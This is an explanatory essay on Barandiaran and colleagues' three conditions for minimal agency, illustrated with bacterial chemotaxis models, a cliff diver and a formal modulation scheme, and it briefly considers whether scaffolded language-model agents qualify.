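# Individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity: three conditions for minimal agency, tested on language-model agents

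## What the three-condition account says and where it came from

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has this capacity. People and dogs are agents, but rivers are not. Philosophers, biologists and robot builders mostly use the word without defining it, because the familiar cases are easy. It is much harder to say in general what separates an agent from a thing that merely moves. The sun rises, but we don't think of its rising as an action. It is less obvious whether a small wheeled robot acts when it moves around an arena, whether a bird acts when it glides on the wind without flapping, or whether a person with Parkinson's disease acts when their hand shakes.

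In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde raised these cases and proposed three conditions for agency. The first is individuality, which means that the system itself, not an observer, draws the line between it and its environment. The second is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system sometimes changes how it and its environment affect each other, in a way that the environment typically does not. The third is normativity, which means that the system regulates its activity by norms it generates, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

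On this account, each condition is necessary and the three together are sufficient. The argument for sufficiency is fairly modest. Barandiaran and colleagues found it very difficult to conceive of a system that met all three conditions and still wasn't an agent. They also called the definition a proposal, open to revision as evidence came in. A system that meets all three conditions has minimal agency, the least it must have to count as acting. Minimal agency doesn't assume thought, intention or consciousness, and a bacterium can have it.

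The three-condition account belongs to the enactive approach, the school of cognitive science that grounds mind in the self-maintaining activity of living and behaving systems. Most of the account's unfamiliar vocabulary comes from this approach, but its immediate target was a set of definitions from artificial intelligence.

### The definitions of the 1990s

In the 1990s AI researchers began to build things they called agents, such as mobile robots, programs that searched networks for data, and animated characters that reacted to a person's gestures. The number of definitions of "agent" grew too. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) collected ten, and also included the FAQ of a mailing list on software agents, whose writers declined to define the term.

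The best-known definition came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook some 200 colleges and universities were using by 1995. They defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as motors or limbs. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that this makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, taking input counts as sensing, and giving output counts as acting.

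Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, instead defined an agent by its goals, as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment". The goals can be states to reach, rewards to maximize, or internal needs to keep within certain bounds. This definition depends on what "tries" and "goals" mean. A marble in a bowl also settles at the bottom and returns there after a push. Explaining why the marble isn't trying to reach the bottom requires an account of trying, which is most of what a definition of agency was supposed to provide.

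Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition of an agent that would exclude ordinary programs. They defined it as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because its output normally has no effect on its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until it is called again. A spell checker fails for the same reasons, although one that corrected mistakes as the user typed might qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser acknowledged and accepted as a risk of having a definition at all.

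The problem is the word "own". They allowed an agent's agenda to consist of goals that another agent designed into it. But then a thermostat's agenda is to hold a temperature that a householder chose, using a mechanism that an engineer built, and it's hard to see what makes that agenda the thermostat's rather than the householder's or the engineer's. The normativity condition is meant to address this gap.

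Barandiaran and colleagues generalized the complaint, arguing that these definitions are incomplete because they rest on terms (sensing, action, goal) that nobody has defined. Understanding agency and understanding action are parallel tasks, so a definition of one can't take the other for granted.

Russell and Norvig meant their notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, and said explicitly that it was not meant to divide the world into agents and non-agents. An engineer who wants to design a better vacuum cleaner loses nothing by calling it an agent. The complaint matters when somebody wants to know whether a given system really is one. The older usage is still current. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook now in its third edition, describes a heater's thermostat as an agent with preferences embedded in it, and treats whether an agent has purposes as a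 modelling assumption that may or may not suit the application.

### What the definitions have in common

Barandiaran and colleagues abstracted from the details of earlier definitions of agency, which left "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within a specific environment. They kept this description bland because they wanted a starting point that nobody would dispute.

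The three conditions follow from defining an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. Individuality requires that something make the system a single thing, distinct from everything else. Interactional asymmetry requires that the system's movements not all be things that merely happen to it. Normativity requires that the system be able to fall short of its goals or norms, as an animal does when it fails to find food. Planets don't meet this last condition, because they cannot fail to obey the laws of nature.

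At each step they added a requirement that the 1990s definitions lacked, that the feature come from the system itself. A boundary that an observer finds convenient doesn't count, and neither does a goal that a designer wrote in. This requirement makes the account strict, and it meant they also had to say what sort of system could supply all three features for itself. Their answer, in brief, was an autonomous system that regulates its coupling with its environment according to norms set by its own viability conditions. Each of these technical terms needs explaining, and a couple of them are misleading in their everyday sense.

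Coupling is the two-way influence between a system and its environment. A hot cup of tea is coupled to the air in the kitchen, because the air cools the tea and the tea warms the air. Anything that exchanges matter or energy with its surroundings is coupled to them, so coupling alone can't pick out agents. An agent also modulates the coupling, which means changing the constraints that govern it. Putting a lid on the cup would be a modulation, which the person drinking the tea can do but the tea can't.

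### From organisms to autonomous systems

The term "autonomous" is misleading because enactive writers mean something much stronger by it than engineers do. Maes called an agent autonomous if it works out for itself how to relate its sensor data to its motor commands, and engineers still use the word in roughly this way for cars and drones. Enactive writers took their idea of autonomy from the philosophy and biology of living things.

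The account draws partly on the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas in the 1960s. An organism constantly takes in and gives off matter, so it can't last the way a stone does, by staying the same lump of matter. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, puts Jonas's point this way: the organization persists while the material keeps changing. An organism therefore has to keep doing something to stay in existence. Jonas concluded that metabolism has an intrinsic goal, namely to be. He also saw a drawback, which he called needful freedom. The more an organism can do, the more things it needs and the more ways it can fail.

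The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar but more exact picture in the early 1970s, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going and make it a distinct unit. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, illustrate this with a cell. Its membrane holds in the catalysts that its chemical reactions need, which would otherwise drift away. Those reactions make the components that repair the membrane, so neither the membrane nor the reactions can last without the other.

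In 1979 Varela generalized the idea. He thought the pattern of dependence mattered, not the chemistry, and he found a similar pattern in nervous systems and immune networks. He also hinted that it might apply to conversations. The enactive notion of an autonomous system comes from this work. Such a system is a network of processes that depend on and enable one another, each of which would run down if cut off from the rest. The heart and lungs are a familiar example. The heart muscle needs the oxygen that breathing brings in, and the breathing muscles need the blood that the heart pumps, so if either the heart or the breathing stops, the other soon stops too.

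Di Paolo and Thompson give a procedure for finding such a network. A scientist intervenes on one process at a time and watches what happens to the others. She ignores effects that only alter a process, as when turning the dial on an air conditioner makes the room warmer or cooler but the temperature is still regulated. If a process stops, as regulation does when somebody pulls the plug, she draws an arrow to it from the process she intervened on. A group of processes is "operationally closed" if each one has an arrow coming in from another member and an arrow going out to another member.

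A closed network can still depend on things outside it. Plants need sunlight, but the sun doesn't need plants, so the sun stays outside the network. The scientist chooses what to measure and may miss the loop if she chooses poorly, but according to Di Paolo and Thompson, her choice doesn't affect whether the loop exists. Without this claim, the individuality condition would again be a matter of convenience.

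### Precariousness and viability

Varela's formal definition of autonomy required only closure, which is easy to achieve. A cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule that refers to its neighbours, can achieve it. Once the grid settles, each cell's resting state depends on the resting states around it. These dependencies form a closed network, but nothing is at stake for the grid or any part of it.

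Di Paolo and Thompson rule out such cases by also requiring precariousness, the tendency of a system's processes to decay unless the system's own activity keeps them going. A leg muscle is precarious because it wastes if the leg is in plaster for a few weeks. A brick on a shelf isn't precarious, at least on any timescale that matters here. If a process would continue without the network because something external sustains it, as when a ventilator keeps someone's lungs moving, it isn't precarious in those circumstances. This proviso matters a great deal for machines, because they depend mostly on people and power stations to keep running.

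Precariousness is a central term in the three conditions, but its meaning is not settled. More than a decade after the conditions appeared, Di Paolo, who helped formulate them, was still working out what the term covers. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) divided precariousness into three types of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. Their test case was a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of a cellular automaton called the Game of Life. They argue that the types differ in which aspects of a system its definition fixes from the outset, and which aspects emerge and will fall apart without upkeep.

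A precarious system has viability conditions, which must hold for it to go on existing as the system it is. A houseplant, for example, needs water, light and a room above freezing. Dry soil is bad for the plant whether or not anybody is around to judge. On the enactive approach, norms can therefore exist in nature without a designer, because they follow from what a system needs to continue.

Bare survival, however, is a crude source of norms. Di Paolo (2005) made this objection to the theory of autopoiesis in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. Segundo-Ortin (2020), in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, explains it with the footprint of a prey animal. The footprint plainly means something to a hungry predator, but it has no direct effect on the predator's metabolism, so it would be meaningless under a theory in which only what sustains or destroys the organism has meaning.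 The theory also can't account for an organism that is surviving well enough and acts to do better.

Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity, the ability of a system to regulate itself with respect to the limits of its own viability. An adaptive system can respond to a trend toward those limits before reaching them. For example, when the soil dries out, a houseplant closes the pores in its leaves and loses less water while it is still well within its limits. Adaptivity adds a distinction between better and worse to the one between alive and dead, and the 2009 definition includes it.

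### Why intention is not required

The enactive account explains agency by how a system maintains itself and deals with its surroundings, without appealing to desires, beliefs or intentions. The standard view in the philosophy of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* associates above all with Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, starts with intentional action and derives the rest of agency from it. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because you turned on the light on purpose. On this view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. On the usual theory, acting intentionally requires desires, beliefs and intentions that cause the right movements in the right way. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have such states.

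The two views are compatible. As the encyclopedia suggests, one can read the standard theory as a theory of intentional agency, which leaves room for more basic kinds. But Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that the usual approach of starting from intentional agency makes it difficult to say anything positive about these basic kinds.

In animals, the capacity for intentions seems to require minimal agency, but in machines it may well not. Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and according to the encyclopedia there is no obvious obstacle to treating artificial systems this way. A chatbot could then count as an intentional agent but not a minimal one, while a bacterium could be a minimal agent but not an intentional one.

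### Language models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce an answer, an essay or code. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of text and then on feedback about its answers. The weights don't change in ordinary use, and the model doesn't run until somebody sends it text.

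A scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools, a repeating loop and sometimes a schedule. A language-model agent is a language model run with a scaffold so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Suppose a user wants to repair a program that keeps crashing. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command as text, such as one that opens a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model's output signals that the job is done or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or money.

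The word "agent" in "language-model agent" is used in its 1990s sense. Such a system takes input from its environment and changes that environment, which affects its next input. It satisfies Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, as does a thermostat, but that doesn't settle whether it has minimal agency. Enactive philosophers and researchers in AI and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry) now use the three conditions to judge such systems, including ChatGPT.

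Barandiaran and colleagues held that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so the fact that computers aren't alive doesn't settle whether they can be agents. They listed patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and moving, and social habits among the processes that might make up an autonomous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that on this account artificial systems lack even minimal agency, but that conclusion depends on reading the account as requiring metabolic self-maintenance, which is more than Barandiaran and colleagues required. In the sentence the encyclopedia quotes in support, they were describing unfinished work, namely how much is "still needed" for artificial agency.

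Researchers disagree about whether a computational system could be autonomous. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argue that a physically built Turing machine, a basic device that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules, already meets two classical enactivist criteria for autonomy: operational closure and structural determinism, which means that a system's own structure determines how it responds to events. They add that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. Di Paolo and Thompson are more doubtful. They argue that a programmer can write a variable that decays, but in a truly autonomous system whatever played the role of that code would itself be at risk of decay, and computers don't typically work like that. They suspect that full autonomy may require a material system whose own processes are precarious and sustain one another.

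Barandiaran and colleagues wrote that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as by optimizing an externally fixed function. Developers train language models through this kind of optimization. That doesn't settle what a trained model might do once it is running inside a scaffold, but anyone who wants to call the result a minimal agent has to show where norms of its own would come from.

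## A bacterium swimming towards food: a system that meets all three conditions

A bacterium swimming towards food is the clearest example of a minimal agent. Biologists have studied this most closely in *Escherichia coli*, and *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how it swims. The cell has flagella, long filaments that rotate like propellers. When they turn counter-clockwise, the cell moves in a nearly straight line, called a run. When they briefly turn clockwise, it tumbles and ends up facing a roughly random direction.

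The cell gets closer to sugar by changing how often it tumbles, since it can't steer. A set of proteins compares the concentration of sugar now with the concentration a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps running. If it isn't, the cell tumbles and tries another direction. Runs towards the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and over many runs the cell tends to get closer. Biologists call this chemotaxis. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that only an observer can see the gradient as a slope in space. The bacterium can register only whether the concentration is going up or down, not its own position or how far it has moved.

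While it swims, the cell is also making itself. Barandiaran reduces this to three reactions in an imaginary protocell, a simple precursor of living cells. Molecule A breaks down into B and some waste. B turns into C and a membrane molecule. C combines with food to make two molecules of A, one more than the cycle began with, and the surplus can replace what decays. The membrane molecules assemble by themselves into a shell around the reactions. It has to let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst, but fast enough to keep the cycle going. A real bacterium has hundreds of kinds of molecules in place of A, B and C, but its parts depend on one another in the same circular way.

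### The definition, clause by clause

Barandiaran and colleagues defined an agent relative to a particular coupling with its environment. Their full definition has five clauses. The first three describe what kind of system an agent is, and the last two describe what it does.

1. The system is autonomous in the enactive sense, a network of interdependent processes that would each tend to run down in isolation. In the bacterium, the reactions that build the membrane and the enzymes (proteins that speed up reactions) form such a network.
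2. The environment consists of the processes outside the network that can affect the system and that the system affects. The sugar around the bacterium qualifies, because it feeds the cell and the cell uses it up.
3. The system depends on certain conditions, which the system itself specifies and which depend in turn on the environment. The cell's chemistry settles which sugars are food and how much is enough. Whether there is enough depends on the surroundings.
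4. The system modulates the coupling. When the flagella switch direction, the cell changes where it goes next, and so how much sugar reaches it.
5. The modulation is adaptive, which means that it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. More sugar keeps the cell's reactions going.

Individuality follows from the first clause, since only the interdependent processes belong to the cell. Normativity follows from the first and third clauses together, because a network that would otherwise run down can do better or worse at meeting the conditions it depends on. Interactional asymmetry follows from the last two clauses.

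The phrase "a particular coupling" matters because the same cell can be an agent in one respect and not in another. Water also seeps through a bacterium's membrane by passive osmosis, which may benefit the cell, but Barandiaran and colleagues didn't count this as agency because the cell's organization doesn't direct it. A cell can also modulate a coupling without swimming. One of their simpler examples is a cell that pumps ions across its membrane against their natural drift.

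### Who draws the boundary

The individuality condition is easiest to understand from things that fail it. Somebody who works with a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp may call them a workplace, but only that person's use of them makes them a unit. A clock is a harder case because its parts are physically joined, but Barandiaran and colleagues argued that what belongs to the clock as a clock still depends on somebody who wants to tell the time. They said much the same about robots. A robot's body moves in one piece, and the robot works well or badly by criteria that its designer finds useful, but neither fact makes it an individual in its own right.

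If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need one too, because observers are also individuals. A second observer would have to draw the boundary of the first, a third that of the second, and so on without end. Jonas had similarly argued that artefacts get their identity from the people who remember and recognize them, so those people must have an identity of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues concluded that an agent has to define its own identity, and that in doing so it also defines what counts as its environment.

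The regress argument proves less than that, because only one individual needs to define itself to stop the regress. Human observers could do this and then draw boundaries around everything else, including bacteria. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that observers are agents and that a definition of agency shouldn't rely on an agent it hasn't explained. This is a reasonable requirement for a theory of agency, but it isn't a finding about cells.

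If a bacterium's membrane ruptures, its reactions run down, whether or not anybody has decided to treat the cell as one thing. This is evidence that the bacterium is an individual. Some theorists reply that even this boundary depends on the observer, an objection that the thermostat illustrates best. Barandiaran and colleagues also limited their claim to agents that are already functioning. A bacterium comes from a parent cell and a long evolutionary history, but it can still define its own identity.

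### From viability to norms

A coffee machine can work badly only by the standard of someone else, such as its designer or user, so the same machine may be broken for one purpose and fine for another. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013), Barandiaran and Egbert ask whether an organism can have a standard that doesn't depend on a designer or user.

The obstacle is David Hume's observation that statements about how things are can't by themselves establish how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert took their answer from Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make something possible. On this approach, what a cell ought to do follows from what must happen for it to exist, rather than from what it happens to be doing. They imagined a cell whose reactions speed up with heat until, above 57°C, it can't expel its waste fast enough and bursts.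 Staying below 57°C is a norm for this cell because its own chemistry sets that limit, and different reactions would have produced a different one.

But if the only norm is "don't cross the line", and crossing it is fatal, the cell can never make a mistake and recover. Barandiaran and Egbert built a simple model of a metabolism to show how failure could come in degrees. It has two quantities, the concentration of food, F, and the concentration of the cell's own working chemicals, A. With the reaction rates they chose, the equation is:

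rate of change of A = 0.5 × F × A² − 0.075 × A³ − A

The first term is the production of new A out of food, which requires A to be there already. The second is the same reaction running backwards, which matters mostly when A is plentiful. The third is decay. A few values show how this works:

| Food (F) | Working chemicals (A) | A produced | A lost | Net rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.800 | 2.600 | +0.200 |
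| 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.575 | 1.753 | −0.178 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.800 | 1.753 | +0.047 |

With food at 1.4, a cell that starts with 2.0 units of A grows until it settles at about 7.57, while one that starts with 1.5 shrinks towards zero. The threshold is about 1.76. It follows from the balance between production and decay under the reaction rates Barandiaran and Egbert chose, and they didn't set it directly. When food is below about 1.1, the cell shrinks towards zero however much A it starts with.

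The last row of the table matters most for norms. A cell with 1.5 units of A and too little food is still alive, and it will recover if its food rises to 1.6. Barandiaran and Egbert called this state precarious, meaning the cell will die if its surroundings stay the same but can be saved if they change. They called a state viable if the cell will survive without any change, and terminal if no change can come fast enough to save it, for example because the membrane can't take in food any faster.

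For every precarious state, they worked out the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to viability in time. They called this map a normative field. A cell that is low on both food and A needs a large increase, while one with plenty of A needs only a small one. In the viable region the field is zero, because the cell doesn't have to do anything.

This let them separate norm-establishing from norm-following, a distinction they took from the philosopher Georges Canguilhem. The metabolism establishes the norms because its dynamics determine the field. Behaviour follows the norms if its effects correlate positively with the field, which here means that the behaviour gets the cell more food when the cell needs it.

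They also gave the cell a noisy version of running and tumbling and released it at different distances from a peak of food. One simulated cell started in a precarious state and wandered the wrong way, but it reached viability, lost it and finally recovered. Another followed the norm for part of the way but died because it had started too far from the food. So a cell's survival doesn't depend only on whether it follows the norm.

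### Does needing something to survive create an "ought"?

A critic can accept all the arithmetic and still deny that it contains any norms. A cell needs sugar to stay alive, just as an engine needs oil to keep running, but neither fact shows that the cell or the engine should keep going. We could also use the same equation to calculate the smallest change that would kill the cell from each state. Those changes would form a second field, pointing towards death, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer the first field.

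The enactive reply is that the two fields don't have equal standing. A cell exists only because its processes have been meeting the conditions for life, and if they stop, there is soon no cell left to do well or badly. This explains why survival is the natural standard for judging a cell. It doesn't give the cell a reason to live, or show that anything would be wrong with a world without it. If "ought" has to mean that, Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" remains. But minimal agency requires only that some outcomes be better or worse for the system itself, and viability seems to provide this.

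A harder problem is that living cells aren't the only things that need certain conditions to persist. A thin layer of liquid heated from below can organize itself into convection cells, whose circulation helps to maintain the pattern. A tornado also sustains itself for as long as the right weather conditions last. If needing certain conditions were enough to create norms, a tornado would be failing by its own standard when the air pressure changed.

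Barandiaran gives two reasons for treating these cases differently. First, simple convection cells have no distinct parts with distinct jobs, whereas a protocell's membrane can let in too much or too little food for the rest of the cell. Second, a tornado can do nothing about changing conditions. Only the first reason concerns norms, since the second is about the capacity to act. The first reason also makes the derivation more demanding than it seems, because a need has to belong to an organization whose parts contribute in different ways. Barandiaran accepts intermediate cases, such as large rotating thunderstorms, so this kind of normativity presumably has no sharp lower limit.

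Other critics hold that norms are social. They argue that following a norm takes more than behaving in a way that fits it. There must be a difference between getting it right and only seeming to, which requires a community whose members can correct one another. Nobody corrects a bacterium, so on this view, if it swims away from sugar, we call that a mistake only because we are interested in whether it lives.

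Segundo-Ortin, criticizing a different theory of agency, observes that social norms can't be the whole explanation, because some animals are agents without having any. This won't persuade a critic who accepts that those animals are agents but denies that they follow norms. Barandiaran and colleagues give a better answer, which is that even a social norm needs an individual who adopts it, succeeds or fails in following it, and is affected by the result. Anyone who holds the social view therefore still has to give an account of that individual. Barandiaran and Egbert add that some social norms have the same structure as biological ones. If everybody lied all the time, communication would be impossible, so truthfulness is a condition for communication in roughly the way that food is a condition for the cell, though the comparison works less well for norms such as table manners.

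The social critics are right that survival can't account for every norm. Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, give the example of a person who accepts hunger to keep a promise. They distinguish basic biological norms from interpersonal and symbolic ones, which can conflict with what the body needs. The 2009 account allows for norms that don't serve survival, because it doesn't tie norms to metabolism. The bacterium needs only basic biological norms to meet the normativity condition.

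The main rival naturalistic theory, which Barandiaran and Egbert attribute chiefly to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, bases norms on evolutionary history. On this theory, an organ or behaviour works properly if it does what natural selection favoured it for doing. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse the explanation, arguing that selection favoured the trait because it was already doing something for the organism. The two theories agree about swimming towards sugar but disagree about a poison that none of the cell's ancestors encountered. On the organizational view, the poison is bad for the cell from the first moment because it disrupts the processes that keep the cell going, whether or not the cell can do anything about it.

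### Behaviour that responds to the cell's own state

Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated cells swam in response to food outside, but not to the level of A inside. This behaviour suited their needs only because more food was always good for them. A norm, as Barandiaran and Egbert understood it, has no causal power of its own, because it's a fact about what would happen to the cell under various conditions. So the cell's behaviour matched its needs only by luck in the model, though in real bacteria natural selection would produce the match. Barandiaran and Egbert asked whether a system that blindly follows its norms in this way is really an agent, and suggested that full agency might require the processes that establish norms to influence the ones that follow them.

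Biologists long thought that real bacteria were blind in this sense. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't metabolize and ignores others that it metabolizes extensively. He also described mutants that could still use a chemical but no longer swam towards it. Adler concluded that the cell responds to a substance's effect on its sensors, not on its metabolism.

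Later evidence complicated this. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops the cells from being attracted to it. Adler had found that *E. coli* isn't attracted to glycerol, which it uses as food, but a later group observed attraction at similar concentrations.

Egbert and colleagues built their 2010 simulation to see what metabolism could do without any sensors. Each simulated bacterium had a simple chemistry in which a catalyst helped make more of itself from two resources, one supplying energy and the other material. The bacterium's chance of tumbling at each step was proportional to the catalyst's concentration. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbled constantly and stayed where it was, while a hungry one kept swimming. In each trial, 100 bacteria started evenly spread over a square arena, 200 units on each side.

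The bacteria gathered around the food. When Egbert and colleagues spread a second kind of food evenly throughout the arena, the bacteria largely stopped moving towards the first, because they already had enough. In another experiment, Egbert and colleagues placed two foods in different corners and, halfway through, added a chemical that prevented the bacteria from using one of them. The bacteria drifted away from that food and stayed at the other. They also moved away from a metabolic poison, which they could detect only through its effect on their chemistry.

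A fixed rule connecting sensors to flagella could not easily reproduce this flexibility. Under such a rule, a substance attracts the cell whenever it triggers the right sensor, whatever the cell needs. In the simulation, attraction depended on the cell's condition and history. One food was useless until a bacterium had picked up a missing ingredient on the far side of the arena, and only bacteria that had been there were drawn to the food. Egbert and colleagues also described two hypothetical substances, each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell steered by its metabolism would respond correctly to each substance alone and to the two together, whereas a cell with fixed sensors would need to evolve special machinery to do so.

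The simulation is a proof of concept and doesn't contain a complete minimal agent. Egbert and colleagues chose the chemical constants by hand, partly so that the model would display the behaviour they were interested in. They built in the membrane instead of having the metabolism produce it. Swimming uses no energy, so a bacterium keeps swimming even when its metabolism has run down. They acknowledged that the catalyst didn't need to make more of itself, and that a simpler reaction would have produced much of the same behaviour. The model does show that an internal chemical can guide behaviour according to the cell's present needs, with no separate sensor. Fumarate, a product of ordinary metabolism, is a candidate for such a chemical in real bacteria. It acts directly on the switch that controls the flagella and makes tumbling more likely. When Egbert and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested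 whether it guides bacteria in the way they proposed.

Responding only to metabolism has drawbacks too. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple versions of both strategies and found that each fails to keep the cell alive in some situations. A simple switch between the two could combine them effectively. Experiments provide evidence that *E. coli* has both mechanisms at once.

We can call a bacterium an agent more confidently if its chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues used a bacterium of this kind as their example of a system that meets all three conditions. A cell with only fixed sensors would satisfy the wording of their fifth clause, since its swimming helps to maintain it, but it is less clear whether the cell would be regulating itself by its own norms. They raised the same question about reflexes, which are useful to an animal but work independently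 of the rest of it, and did not settle it.

### Moreno's stricter model

The philosopher Alvaro Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest known agent from the simplest possible one, whether built or arising at the origin of life. He looks for the basic organization and materials that any agent would need. According to Militello's (2019) summary in *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell*, Moreno's minimal agent has a metabolism that produces the system and a regulatory subsystem that controls how the system changes its surroundings. The subsystem has to be "dynamically decoupled" from the metabolism, so its activity isn't just a by-product of metabolic activity. This lets the agent assess successive situations and select the response that works in each. In Moreno's words, an agent can "actively seek to improve its situation" as well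 as keep it from getting worse.

This seems at first to contradict a footnote in the 2009 account, where Barandiaran and colleagues said that the modulation must come from the system as a whole and not from a subsystem in charge of regulation. They reasoned that a subsystem following a fixed norm, whatever the agent's state, would amount to an outside constraint on the agent.

The simplest cases each meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. The bacteria in the 2010 simulation have no separate regulatory subsystem, so they fail Moreno's test, but their metabolism controls their swimming directly, as the footnote requires. A bacterium as Adler described it has the sort of separate signalling system that Moreno requires, but that system works the same way whether the cell is starving or full, which the footnote rules out.

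The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a regulatory subsystem can have its own dynamics and still respond to the cell's needs, provided that the metabolism both builds it and continues to influence it. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argued that in the most basic living systems, acting on the environment and building oneself are two aspects of a single organization, and become distinguishable only later in evolution. *E. coli* appears to combine a regulatory subsystem that has its own dynamics with continuing metabolic influence. Its signalling proteins form a distinct pathway between its sensors and its flagella, and there is evidence that the cell's energy production influences that pathway as the cell swims.

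## The diver, the tremor and the kitten: what it takes to be the source of an action

Two people fall from the same cliff into the sea. One slipped and the other dived. Gravity and air resistance affect both falls in much the same way, but only the dive is something a person did rather than something that happened to them. Individuality can't explain the difference, since both people have living bodies that maintain themselves. The difference must lie in how each fall began, which is the subject of the second condition, interactional asymmetry.

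### Energy and influence

One natural idea is that agents power their own movements. Barandiaran and colleagues found versions of this idea in work by Stuart Kauffman and by Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno. A cell uses energy released by some reactions to drive others, which lets it do work that wouldn't otherwise happen, such as pumping ions out through its membrane. This account explains why a cell is active when it pumps ions but not when it swells with water until it bursts.

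The idea that the source of an action is whatever supplies its energy has trouble with a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which moves its wings only slightly and spends very little energy, so the wind would be the source of the flight. Barandiaran and colleagues agreed that the wing movements cause the bird to go where it goes, but pointed out that this is a different notion of cause, because those movements supply only a small part of the energy that moves the bird. The diver raises the same problem. If a diver pushes off hard enough to rise 30 centimetres and then falls to 10 metres below the ledge, the legs supply about 3% of the energy and gravity supplies the rest.

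On the statistical account, the source is instead the side that has more influence on what happens next. A common measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a child flicks a light switch at random and the lamp always follows, knowing the position of the switch removes all doubt about the lamp, so the mutual information is one bit. Seeing the lamp removes just as much doubt about the switch, so mutual information can't show which one influences the other, and researchers also look at timing. If changes inside a system regularly come before changes around it and help to predict them, the system counts as the source.

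Such measures need a lot of data. They also typically assume that the statistics stay the same over time and that the system is roughly linear, with effects roughly proportional to causes. A dive is one short event. Except for a split second at the edge, gravity, air friction and wind dominate it, as they dominate the slip. A large sample of nearly identical dives and slips might reveal the difference, as Barandiaran and colleagues allowed, but someone who dives only once has still dived, so what makes a dive an action can't be a pattern across many dives.

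### Changing the terms of the coupling

Barandiaran and colleagues settled for something weaker than causation, namely modulation. They accepted that the coupling itself is symmetrical, but held that typically only the agent changes its terms. Three equations express this:

1. dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
2. dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
3. Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of the environment. The first equation gives the rate at which S changes, using a rule F applied to both states. The second does the same for E, using a rule G. Q is all the conditions that govern the coupling, including constraints inside the system and the environment. The part of Q that the system can alter is p, and Δp is the alteration. H is the rule by which the system's own state produces that alteration, and T is the interval during which it does so.

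For the diver, S includes posture, speed and muscle tension, while E includes the rock, the air and the water. Q includes gravity, the shape of the cliff and p, the contact between the diver's feet and the ground. While that contact lasts, the ground holds the diver up. Over an interval T of perhaps half a second, the diver's legs straighten and the contact ends. F and G then describe a body in free fall, because Q has changed. The diver adds almost nothing to the fall itself, but ended the conditions that were preventing it.

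If a ledge collapses under somebody, the change in p comes from the environment and the third equation doesn't apply. A person who slips on wet rock is harder to exclude. Their own leg put their foot on the wet patch, so a change in S led to a change in p, much as it did for the diver. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to modulate its coupling "systematically and repeatedly", which rules out a freak accident. They also admitted that interactional asymmetry doesn't fully capture how an action aims at an outcome, and left that to normativity. So the second condition separates diving from being pushed, but the third is needed to separate diving from every kind of slip.

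If the diver had been standing two steps back from the edge, the same leg movement would have produced a small hop. An action therefore depends on its context as well as on the agent. McGann, in *Situated Agency* (2014), went further, concluding from the 2009 account that agency emerges in the interaction and doesn't occur within the agent at all. The hop supports this to the extent that the leg movement alone doesn't identify a dive. But McGann also accepted that agency belongs to the individual, because it is changes in the agent's state that alter the coupling. The third equation is consistent with this, since only S appears on its right-hand side.

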